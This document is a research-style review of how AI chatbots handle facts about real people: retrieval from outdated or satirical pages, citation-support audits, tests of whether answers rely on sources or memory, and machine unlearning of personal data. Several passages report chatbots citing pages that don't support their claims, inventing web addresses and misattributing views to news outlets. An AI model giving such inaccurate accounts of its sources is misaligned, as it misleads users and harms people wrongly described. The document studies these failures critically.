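A page can be about the right person and still lead to a false statement, for example if it is out of date. A local newspaper may report an arrest and never mention that prosecutors dropped the charge six months later. The article was accurate when it appeared, and it may be the only thing online about the person arrested. A model that writes "was arrested in 2019" repeats the article correctly but leaves a false impression, and one that writes "faces charges" is wrong. A model answering from memory can make the same mistakes, because it may have learned from the same article. With retrieval, though, it can give the article's date and search for a later one.

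Other pages mention a claim in order to reject it. In May 2024, according to the Associated Press, a researcher asked Google how many American presidents had been Muslim, and the AI Overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. It cited a chapter in an academic book that discussed the conspiracy theory without endorsing it. Martin Bernklau's trouble with Copilot was similar, since his name appeared next to the crimes he had reported on. Holmen now has this problem too. Before 2025 no known page connected him with a murder, and today hundreds of news articles do, all explaining that ChatGPT made it up. A model that reads carelessly now has more material to misread than it had before he complained.

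Retrieval can lead a model to repeat satire as fact when there are few other sources. In the same month, an AI Overview advised people to eat a small rock a day, based on an article from the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a geology software company had reposted. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained that hardly anyone had written seriously about eating rocks, and called such a gap a "data void".

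Most questions about private individuals fall into a data void, where a search returns little or nothing relevant. If a user asks whether a particular plumber has ever defrauded a customer, no website will state that he hasn't, because people don't write about frauds that never happened. The pages that match the query closely are likely to be about other plumbers, other people with his name, or a joke. Retrieval can therefore find evidence for an accusation but rarely any against it, so a system that finds nothing has to stop rather than guess.

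AI-written pages make the problem worse. In 2024 *The New York Times* described BNN Breaking, a site that used AI to rewrite other outlets' articles. The site had put a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning on a story about the trial of a different, unnamed broadcaster for alleged sexual misconduct, and Microsoft's news portal MSN had promoted the story. A chatbot that retrieves such a page is using another AI system's guess, presented as news.

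Copies also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that a person has a certain conviction, and a page reporting it is 100 times as likely to exist if the conviction is real. One such page raises the odds to 1 to 10, or about a 9 percent chance. Three independent pages would raise them to 1,000 to 1, but if two of the three were copied from the first, the odds would stay at 1 to 10. A user who sees three links will tend to assume they are independent, and a system that counts agreeing pages will overestimate the odds unless it traces where each page got its information.

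### Which people, and which claims

The evidence favours retrieval most clearly for facts that change, such as who holds an office or where somebody works, when the person has a reliable page and a distinctive name. The index swap with world leaders, the FActScore biographies and PopQA all support this. The gain should be especially large for local officials and working professionals, provided that the model uses the retrieved text accurately. GPT-4o did so in 2026 but three of its rivals didn't, so an operator should have to test its own system before relying on search.

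Search makes little difference to the accuracy of fixed facts about famous people, and the main reason to cite a source for them is to let people correct the answer. Neither search nor memory can be trusted much for accusations against private individuals, because a model may invent an accusation when answering from memory or find one about someone else with the same name when searching. A sensible system would name the accused only if the retrieved page matched the person on something besides the name, such as an age, a town or an employer. No published test shows how many false accusations that check would stop, or how many true and important ones it would block.

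Two experiments could settle most of this. One extends the comparison of memory and search that would measure exposure. The model would also answer with search plus an identity check, and the volunteers would mark every statement as true, false or about somebody else. The researchers would count refusals separately. They would need about 590 people per condition to distinguish a namesake error rate of 2 percent from one of 5 percent, if each condition used different people. That is roughly twenty times as many as Chen and colleagues tested.

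The other experiment would use invented people in a closed collection of web pages, so no real person could be harmed. Researchers could give a fictional dentist a clean biography, then add, one at a time, a page about a convicted namesake, an old arrest report with no follow-up, a satirical article and five AI-written copies of that article. Comparing the model's answers after each addition would show which kinds of page cause errors. The experiment would also show whether a warning in the instructions is enough to prevent these errors or whether the operator has to filter the pages before the model reads them.

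## Do the citations support the answer, and did the answer come from them?

Even when a search finds a good page about the right person, the answer may not match the page. Several groups have checked how often citations support chatbots' claims, which anyone can do by opening the cited pages. Fewer have tested whether the model took its claims from those pages, because a reader can't see that from the answer.

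### What counts as support

The "according to" test that Worledge and colleagues used comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement passes if the system supplies a source with it and an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the relevant part of the source and s is the statement. Statements that pass are "attributable to identified sources".

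The reader first has to spell out what the statement means in context. In the paper's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The reader can't check that sentence by itself, so they have to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". A Wikipedia paragraph saying that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album came out in November 1968 supports this, although the reader has to do the subtraction.

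This step matters a lot for claims about people. The articles behind Google's false summary about Ashley MacIsaac fail it because they were about another man. The definition also specifies a time, so a 2019 article about an arrest can't support "faces charges" in an answer written in 2026.

Rashkin and colleagues leave the truth of the statement and the quality of the source to other tests, so an answer that recommended eating rocks and cited *The Onion* would pass theirs.

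### Scoring a whole answer

An answer usually contains several statements, and its citations may support some but not others. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two scores for this.

Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need a citation

Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

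Recall falls when claims lack support, and precision falls when an answer contains useless citations. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and want a citation for every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". They exempt only sentences such as a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

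A citation that supports just part of a sentence counts towards precision only if the cited pages together cover the whole sentence and no single page does. The table applies these rules to an invented answer about Tobina Wexcombe, a fictional vet in a fictional town.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobina Wexcombe is a vet in Harrowmere. | Newspaper profile, practice website | Both state it | Yes | 2 of 2 |
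| She opened her practice in 2014 and joined a charity's board in 2020. | Practice website, charity newsletter | The website gives the opening, the newsletter the board seat | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
| She has won a national award for treating farm animals. | Practice website | Farm animals, but no award | No | 0 of 1 |
| In 2021 the regulator suspended her licence. | Disciplinary notice | The suspension of another vet called Wexcombe | No | 0 of 1 |
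| She has two children. | None | | No | |

Two of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 40 percent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67 percent. Liu and colleagues also take the harmonic mean of the two scores, which here is 50 percent.

If the person checking the answer doesn't notice that the disciplinary notice concerns another vet, recall rises to 60 percent and precision to 83 percent, so the most damaging sentence in the answer improves both scores. Even if the checker does notice, the false claim that she was suspended lowers recall no more than the unsourced claim that she has two children. An audit of answers about people should therefore include a separate check that each source is about the right person, and it should score accusations separately.

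Citations for trivial details can also inflate precision. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. All five citations in the response are attached to the word "novel" or the book's title, and none to the answer, "three months".

### Audits up to 2025

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat), and 34 people graded the answers. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they followed. Answers that people found more useful tended to have worse citations (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copied heavily from their sources, which makes a citation accurate but often leaves the question only partly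 answered.

These systems are long out of date, but a later result was worse. In 2024, Worledge and colleagues found that Google's Gemini properly cited only 15.0 percent of its sentences. The citations came from Gemini's "Double-check response" feature, which looks for sources after the model has written its answer.

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether chatbots could identify the source of an article excerpt. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight search chatbots, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any of the excerpts into Google returned the original article among the first three results.

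The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37 percent for Perplexity and 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Grok 3 gave a citation that led to an error page for 154 of its 200 prompts. Chatbots also linked to copies of articles on sites such as Yahoo News, and those copies might not include corrections made to the originals.

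Ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot to identify a quotation, and the Tow Center ran each query only once. EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is closer to normal use. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, coordinated 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, which put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 responses from May and June 2025.

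The graders found a significant sourcing problem in 31 percent of the responses, a higher share than for any other kind of fault. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini often credited a broadcaster by name without linking to it. The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible". The graders worked for organisations with an interest in how chatbots treat their journalism, but anyone can easily confirm many of the faults.

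Several of the examples concern named people. Perplexity claimed that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited doesn't. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Perplexity also named five of his children without a source. The Canadian broadcaster CBC worried that readers would attribute this information to CBC because the answer cited its pages further down.

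In another answer, Perplexity treated missing information as a denial. Georgia's public broadcaster had published nothing about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, but Perplexity concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. By the same faulty reasoning, an AI could clear someone who had defrauded a customer.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the claim. An AI overview at issue in a Munich court case had a similar fault, since the first page it cited never mentioned the plaintiffs.

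### Audits from 2026

Newer systems seem to do better. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a study of Google's AI Overviews in which one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. That rate can't be compared directly with the 51.5 percent from 2023, because Liu and colleagues graded whole sentences, and a sentence failed if any part of it lacked support. If each sentence contained three claims and the errors were independent, about 30 percent of sentences would still contain an unsupported claim. At the same rate, a ten-claim summary of someone's life would contain about one unsupported claim on average.

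The 2026 audit that comes closest to questions about people is also the least well documented. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), a post on a blog that collects AI's failings, reports that Haus Research checked 1,826 of Perplexity's citations for claims about 210 technology companies. About 35 percent led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the cited figures. Citations for questions about who runs a company did worst, with only 44.3 percent passing, perhaps partly because company leadership changes often. Checking whether a figure appears on a page is also a much cruder test than checking whether the page supports the sentence, so the result is best treated as a reason to run a proper audit.

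Research agents run many searches and write long reports, and some of the pages they cite don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that commercial models and agents fabricated 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited. It also quotes an earlier benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78 percent of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search. Scores like these can be too high if the benchmark assumes that every cited page exists. For example, if 10 percent of the cited addresses are invented and 90 percent of the remaining citations support their claims, only 81 percent of all the citations do.

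In many research agents, one model searches and writes notes, and another turns the notes into a report. A citation can get lost between them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines such systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q, and separates four faults that would look much the same to a reader. For the date when Tobina Wexcombe opened her practice, they would be:

- Nothing that the writing model received fully supports the date.
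- The notes contain the date but never had a source for it.
- The notes cite the practice website, but the report gives the date without a citation.
- The notes cite the practice website, but the report cites only the charity newsletter.

In the last two cases, the system had the right source but lost it, so the operator can correct the answer from its own records. In the first case, the operator has no source to correct the answer with and should remove the claim.

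### When the citation moves

A model can add claims of its own even when it has good sources. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and told them to write a biography or another text using only those claims. When the models had to include every claim, more than 70 percent of the texts added something or left a claim out, so this figure slightly overstates how often they added to the list. When omissions were allowed, at least 30 percent of the texts contained something that wasn't on the list. The best models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

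An auditor can find additions like these by comparing the text with the list. Finding out where a claim came from is harder when the page and the model's memory agree. Wallat and colleagues propose two checks. If somebody alters the relevant information in the cited page, the model should change its statement or use other evidence. If somebody adds an irrelevant page and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

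They tried the second check on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to answer from documents. They copied a few words from the model's answer into another page and asked the question again. When that page was chosen at random, the model cited it for 12 percent of the statements that reappeared. The rate rose to 57 percent when the model had marked the page as relevant but hadn't cited it at first.

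The "one citation in seven" that Khan and Bhuyan found comes from the same kind of test on a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there. The rate was between 9 and 15 percent on three sets of questions from Wikipedia but only 2.9 percent on a set from the wider web, so no single rate describes the model. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, regardless of whether they cited the right page, and these agents did no better.

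These tests show that a citation is an unreliable record of where an answer came from, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong source. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the added words were in the cartoon summary, so a model that cited it could be following its instructions too literally.

Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. They asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On questions that needed some reasoning and whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine did worse with the invented version. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percent. When the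 models failed, they rarely gave the answer that was true of the real topic. Familiarity with a topic therefore seems to help a model understand a text about it, even when the model isn't repeating remembered facts.

This is slightly worrying for private individuals. A model has about as little information on Arve Hjalmar Holmen's life before the ChatGPT story as on an invented person's, so it may read a page about him less accurately than a page about a celebrity. The effect may be smaller than in the experiment, since a page about a private individual still mentions real towns and employers.

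### Famous names in silent texts

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether models stick to a text about a person. It studies annotation, in which a researcher asks a model to label many texts according to what each one states. Wang and Song gave short texts to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna and asked for the described person's occupation, age bracket, country of residence and gender. They told the models to use only information that the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer "cannot determine".

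Wang and Song took the names of 995 public figures whose biographies are among the most viewed on English Wikipedia and paired each with up to four control names. One kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated synthetic name that matched the figure's region and gender. They put every name in a group into the same text, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name.

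Some texts contradicted the public figure's real life. The person might be a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg, with these facts either stated outright or implied by details such as fixing leaking pipes. Other texts gave no information about the person's occupation, age or country, so the only valid answer was "cannot determine". In one of these, the person had joined a community choir and practised every evening. Each model received 121,594 different prompts over the whole study, including one for each name that checked whether the model recognised it. The models recognised between 93 and 99 percent of the public figures.

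None of the three models gave the remembered label when the text contradicted it. When the text didn't give an occupation, age or country, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled one in, but GPT-5.6 Luna did. It supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for synthetic ones, the age 14.9 points more often, and the country 6.8 points more often. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a text that mentioned only her long walks and vegetable garden.

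The results for the control names make it fairly certain that the labels came from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in a label for about 1 percent of the near misses, but never for the synthetic names, the names that shared only a first name or surname with the public figure, or the 14 figures it hadn't recognised. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people who had attracted steady attention over the year and 7.3 points for people who were famous for a single month.

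Wang and Song then added one sentence to the instructions to see whether incentives mattered. In separate runs, they tried two safeguards. One reminded the model that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure and "they are not that figure", and the other replaced the name with a placeholder. The table gives GPT-5.6 Luna's results for silent texts, in percentage points above the rate for synthetic names.

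| Change to the prompt | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Inaccurate annotators lose their place | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus for every specific label | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Reminder about namesakes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Name replaced by a placeholder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bonus has the effect Kalai and colleagues would predict, since it rewards the model for not declining. The threat's effect is more surprising, because the threat concerns only accuracy. If the model takes "accurate" to mean true of the famous person, its memory is very reliable. So an operator who tells a chatbot to be accurate about people could get more claims from memory, unless the instructions make clear that the answer must match the source.

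When a text did indicate the person's gender, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9 to 77.7 percent, apparently because it made the model rely less on even clear pronouns. Replacing the name raised that accuracy to 100 percent for all three models. A retrieval system, though, needs the name to search and to tell namesakes apart, so an operator could hide it only after confirming that the pages are about the right person.

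Famous names affected judgements as well as facts. Wang and Song asked the models to rate job applicants for a senior leadership role from 1 to 10, using notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.22 with GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers explored their data on 300 of the figures and kept the other 695 for confirmation. The Gemini result held up in the confirmation set, as did the main results on silent texts, but the GPT rating result wasn't significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The shifts are small, but sharing a famous person's name is no reason for an applicant to be rated higher.

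### Why a fact-check finds nothing wrong

Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in 359 occupations, ages and countries for famous names in texts that didn't give those details. Of these, 354 (98.6 percent) were true of the public figure with that name. A fact-checker who looked up each name, however carefully, would approve nearly all of them, even though the texts supported none.

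The fault leads to a false answer when the text is about a different person with the same name. If the Sheryl Crow with the vegetable garden is a retired accountant, "entertainment" is wrong about her, and the fact-checker will probably make the same mistake as the model.

A reader can catch an unsupported answer by opening the cited text and comparing the two. Wang and Song could tell that the model was answering from memory only because they had written texts that left the facts out. When a cited page does state a person's occupation, a correct answer passes both a fact-check and a support check even if it came from the model's memory.

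Given the results for contradictory and silent texts, a person who wants an error corrected is probably better served by a published correction than by a deletion, at least when the person doesn't want the fact forgotten. If a newspaper replaces a wrong date of birth with the right one, the page contradicts the model's memory, and all three models followed the text in that situation. If the newspaper only deletes the wrong date, the page no longer gives a date, and a model like GPT-5.6 Luna may give the one it learned in training.

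### From labelling to chat

Wang and Song's percentages don't transfer directly to chatbots, because their models were strictly instructed to use only the text and chatbots usually aren't. Most people who ask a chatbot about Sheryl Crow would be annoyed if it didn't call her a singer because the retrieved page mentioned only her garden. With looser instructions, models may well use memory more often, and even the two that never did so in the experiment might.

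The annotation task also offered "cannot determine" as a standard option for every label. A chatbot writing a biography isn't offered that option and has to leave a sentence out on its own. Its sources are also longer and messier than the two sentences about a choir used in the experiment, and they may disagree with each other. The models in the experiment didn't cite anything, so the results don't measure how often a chatbot would cite an unrelated page for a fact it produced from memory.

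In the experiment the models always had a text to read, but a chatbot may not search at all. If it doesn't, even a model that follows a text over its memory has no text to correct it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test that *Wired* ran after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers, including "That didn't happen".

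Because the findings are based on famous names, they apply less to most private individuals. Models remember almost nothing about these people, so they have little to add from memory. Those most at risk are probably private individuals who share a name with a celebrity, and people like Holmen, whom the news has tied to a false story that newer models may have learned.

### A test for a deployed system

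An operator could test whether an answer relies on the retrieved pages by saving those pages, making small changes to them, and running the question again. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses saved pages this way to study how a document's presentation affects which documents a model cites. The model receives an ordinary instruction to answer from the sources, with no mention of the comparison.

For a claim such as "she opened her practice in 2014", the test would have four versions:

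1. The operator runs the question several times with the pages unchanged, because a model's answers vary by chance.
2. The operator changes 2014 to 2016 on every saved page that contains the date. The answer should change to 2016.
3. The operator deletes the date from every page. The answer should leave it out or mention that the sources don't give it.
4. The operator restores the date and copies a few words of the answer into an irrelevant page. The citation should stay where it was.

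The second and fourth versions are the two checks that Wallat and colleagues proposed, but the third is essential. GPT-5.6 Luna would probably pass the second version every time, since it always followed a text that contradicted its memory, and only the deletion would reveal that it sometimes falls back on what it remembers. The deletion also measures what the person described cares about, which is whether the claim disappears when its source does. The result can be a single number:

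reliance = P(claim | date on the pages) − P(claim | date deleted)

If the model gives the date in 96 percent of runs with the pages intact and in 17 percent after the operator deletes the date from them, reliance is 79 percentage points. Reliance near zero means that the cited page makes almost no difference to the answer. The operator has to delete the date from every saved page that contains it, because a model that takes the date from a second website is still relying on a source.

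The number of trials depends on how rare a fault the operator wants to find. If a model answers from memory 17 percent of the time, 17 deletions give a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. The test set should include people with famous namesakes and people whose pages have recently changed, because an average over ordinary celebrities could hide failures in both groups.

The operator can do all of this with edited copies of pages on its own computers, without changing a real website. Outside auditors have fewer options. They can publish pages about invented people, but a model has no memories of those people to use instead of the pages, and auditors can't delete a sentence from a newspaper's archive. To test whether answers about real people rely on the retrieved pages, they would need the operator to let them replay questions with edited copies of those pages.

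## Can facts about a person be removed from a model?

After a newspaper deletes a wrong date of birth, a chatbot may still give the date it learned in training. One remedy is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. To do this for one person, an operator has to know what the model has learned about them, and someone has to check afterwards that the fact is gone.

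### Finding out what a model holds

A search company can look up a name in its index and list the pages that mention it, but a model's weights contain no such list. Asking the model is unreliable, because it may not state a fact it has learned or may make one up. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) instead measures how plausible a model rates a true statement about a person compared with false ones. Its method, WikiMem, has five steps.

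1. The tester picks one of 243 properties, such as occupation, from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and takes several sentences that express it ("Jane Doe's profession is ...").
2. The tester completes each sentence with the true value and with 100 false ones from other people's entries.
3. The model assigns each sentence a negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower the less the sentence surprises it.
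4. The tester corrects these numbers for what the model would guess about anybody, or about anybody with a similar name.
5. If the true value then ranks first, the model counts as having memorised it.

The correction in the fourth step is

score(value) = [NLL(generic) − NLL(name)] − α × average of [NLL(generic) − NLL(similar name)]

where every NLL is for a sentence containing that value. The generic subject is "This person", and the similar names are scrambled versions such as "Enaj Doe". Staufer sets α to 1, at which point the generic terms cancel:

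score(value) = average NLL(similar names) − NLL(name)

A value therefore scores well if it is more likely after the real name than after the scrambled names. Suppose a model gives "nurse" a 5 percent probability both after the name of Tobina Wexcombe, the invented vet, and after the scrambled names, but gives "vet" 2 percent after her name and only 0.1 percent after the scrambled ones. "Nurse" scores 0 and "vet" scores about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. The method detects that the model associates her with animals, even though the model would more often call her a nurse if asked.

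Staufer tested whether language models had memorised the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata, half of them well known. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had memorised 38.8 percent of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4 percent of the facts about the rest. Mistral Small, which is three times as large, had memorised 6.9 percent of the facts about the lesser-known people, and nothing about 46 of those 100.

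These figures are strict because they count a fact only if the true value ranks first consistently across phrasings. When one successful phrasing was enough, Llama's rate for the well-known people rose above 80 percent. The looser count better reflects the risk to the person described, since a single question that brings out a fact can do harm. But it also includes successes due to chance. Ranked against 100 false values, the true one would come first by chance about once in 101 tries, so eleven independent phrasings would produce at least one such success for about one fact in ten.

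### Memory, or a guess from the name?

Even the lesser-known people in that test had Wikidata entries. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) applied the method to people who mostly have no entry. They first compared eight models on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Then 303 European Union residents tried a version of the tool on themselves, choosing which of 50 attributes to test. This part used only GPT-4o to limit costs.

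GPT-4o got 11 of the 50 attributes right for at least 60 percent of the participants who tested them. That is a less alarming result than it sounds. One of the 11 was the number of people the participant had killed, which eight participants tested and for which the right answer was presumably zero. Another, awards received, rests on three people. The better-tested attributes show a clear pattern:

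| Attribute | GPT-4o correct | Participants who said it was online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% |
| Residence | 29% | 58% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |

GPT-4o did well on facts that a stranger could guess from a first name, a surname and some knowledge of Europe. It did not do well on occupation, although most participants said theirs was online, which suggests that it was not recalling pages about them. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3 percent accuracy, compared with 28.4 percent for the rest. Having a rare name made almost no difference, although it should help a model recall facts about the right person.

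Staufer and Morehouse argue that guessing doesn't fully explain the correct answers. Accuracy was 60.8 percent for attributes that participants had seen or put online and 32.2 percent for the others. However, people very often put some easily guessed attributes online, such as gender, so this comparison partly measures how guessable an attribute is. They also point out that GPT-4o did well on blue-eyed participants, whereas a model that always guessed the most common colour would have answered brown.

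The prompts may have led GPT-4o to answer "blue" for eye color. Its interface doesn't let outsiders score arbitrary sentences, so the tool sent unfinished sentences and asked the model to complete the last word. Some ended in the first two letters of the participant's true answer, and others in random pairs of letters. The random pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" could come only from a true answer. A model can complete "bl" as "blue" without any information about the person. Staufer and Morehouse subtract the model's answers for an unnamed person, which should remove part of this effect, but they rank values more by how often each appears than by its probability. Repeating the prompts with the participants' names shuffled would show how much the names contributed.

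GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's full dates of birth with a precision of at least 83 percent, which is too high to be explained by guessing from their names.

Deleting records about a person cannot remove what a model infers about them from patterns in other people's data. Suppose an operator deletes every page about a woman with a Portuguese surname, then trains a new model from scratch. The new model will still infer that she probably speaks Portuguese, because it learned the pattern from data about thousands of other people. The operator would have to train the model not to make that inference, or stop it from stating the result.

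Seventy-two percent of the participants said they would like language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them, although they considered only 4 percent of the outputs they had seen to be privacy violations.

### Changing the weights

The surest way to remove what a model learned from certain documents is to train it again without them, but this is too expensive to do for each request, so most researchers adjust the existing weights. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Du and colleagues write the usual aim as a quantity to make as small as possible:

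J(θ) = λ_f × L_forget(θ) + λ_r × L_retain(θ) + γ × Ω(θ, θ₀)

θ stands for the new weights and θ₀ for the old ones. L_forget is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted facts, which researchers call the forget set. L_retain is the model's ordinary error on facts it should keep. Ω penalises new weights that are far from the old ones. The three multipliers set how much each part counts.

The oldest choice for L_forget is the negative of the model's ordinary error on the forget set. Minimizing L_forget increases that error, so this method, called gradient ascent, is normal training run in reverse. Because the error can grow without limit, the procedure keeps increasing it after the model has lost the answer, and soon damages the model's ability to write at all.

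In 2024 Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which slows down as it succeeds. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), with r = P_new(answer | question) / P_old(answer | question)

P_old is the probability that the original model gave the unwanted answer, and P_new is the probability that the changed model gives it. The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. The setting β controls how soon the method eases off, and the factor 2/β makes its first step the same size as a step of gradient ascent. After that, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to

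2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β at 1, this is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Under gradient ascent it would stay at 1. A smaller β delays the decline, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

The standard test is TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used several methods to try to make Llama 2 7B forget a tenth of the authors. The figures are the probability that the model gave the original answers.

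| Method | Authors to forget | Other invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained facts | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) made the model forget the fictional authors it was meant to remember almost as thoroughly as the ones it was meant to forget. Its answers about real authors hardly got worse, so the damage was mainly to its knowledge of the people most similar to those targeted for removal. Adding a training term for retained facts protected the other fictional authors, but the model then forgot the targets less thoroughly.

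Improving forgetting doesn't always make retention worse. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues found that giving retained facts more weight in NPO at first improved both, and only later made forgetting worse. The ranking of methods also depends on the scoring. One method suppressed the targets strongly but scored badly on privacy, because it left the model behaving differently from one that had never seen them. It moved ahead of its rivals when the researchers left privacy out of the score.

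The RWKU benchmark uses 200 real people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. It is more realistic because the tester has no access to the training documents about them and has to work from text that the model produces. Kim and colleagues tested their own method on ten of these people, one at a time, and report a competitive balance between forgetting and retention. But RWKU lacks TOFU's great advantage, a comparison model that was never trained on facts about the subjects, because nobody is going to retrain Llama 2 without the texts that mention someone like Donald Trump. Its subjects are also far more famous than Arve Hjalmar Holmen. They appear in so many texts that removing them is presumably very hard, and few of them have a good claim to be forgotten.

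### Forgetting on the surface

A model that stops answering a question may still contain the answer. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on emails from the energy company Enron and compared 19 methods for making it unlearn the personal details in them. Before unlearning, the model answered 14.5 percent of direct questions about these details correctly. The basic forms of two methods, gradient ascent and NPO, reduced this to below 0.5 percent, close to the 0.02 percent for a model not trained on the emails.

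Unlearning worked by that test, but a layer-by-layer comparison of the models showed that most methods had mainly changed the final layers and left the intermediate ones largely as they were. Under more determined attempts to extract the details, most of the unlearned models revealed far more than the model that had never been trained on them. The method that best resisted these attempts changes the intermediate layers directly, but it also seriously harmed the model's ability to answer ordinary questions. Another method, which trained the model on mismatched answers, raised the rate on direct questions to about 41 percent.

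The forgetting also spread. The researchers named only some of the details for removal, yet the model became just as reluctant to state the others. Who had emailed whom didn't predict which details went (the correlation was −0.05). Much better was a measure of whether two details pull the weights in the same direction during training, which had a correlation of 0.73 under gradient ascent. To a first approximation, one unlearning step raises the error on some other fact by

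step size × (g_request · g_other)

where each g is the direction in which a fact pushes the weights, and the dot product is large when the two directions agree. One person's request can therefore change what a model says about a stranger, and neither of them could have foreseen it.

### Asking for the wrong things

All these experiments assume that the operator knows exactly what to remove. A real person can list facts they want gone, but can't see which of them the model holds. Kim and colleagues imitated this with 20 of the TOFU authors. For each one, the model had learned ten facts, of which the request named only five. A second version of the request added five facts that the model had never learned. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the probabilities of the original answers were:

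| Request | Facts named | Known facts left out | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Five known facts | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Five known and five unknown facts | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

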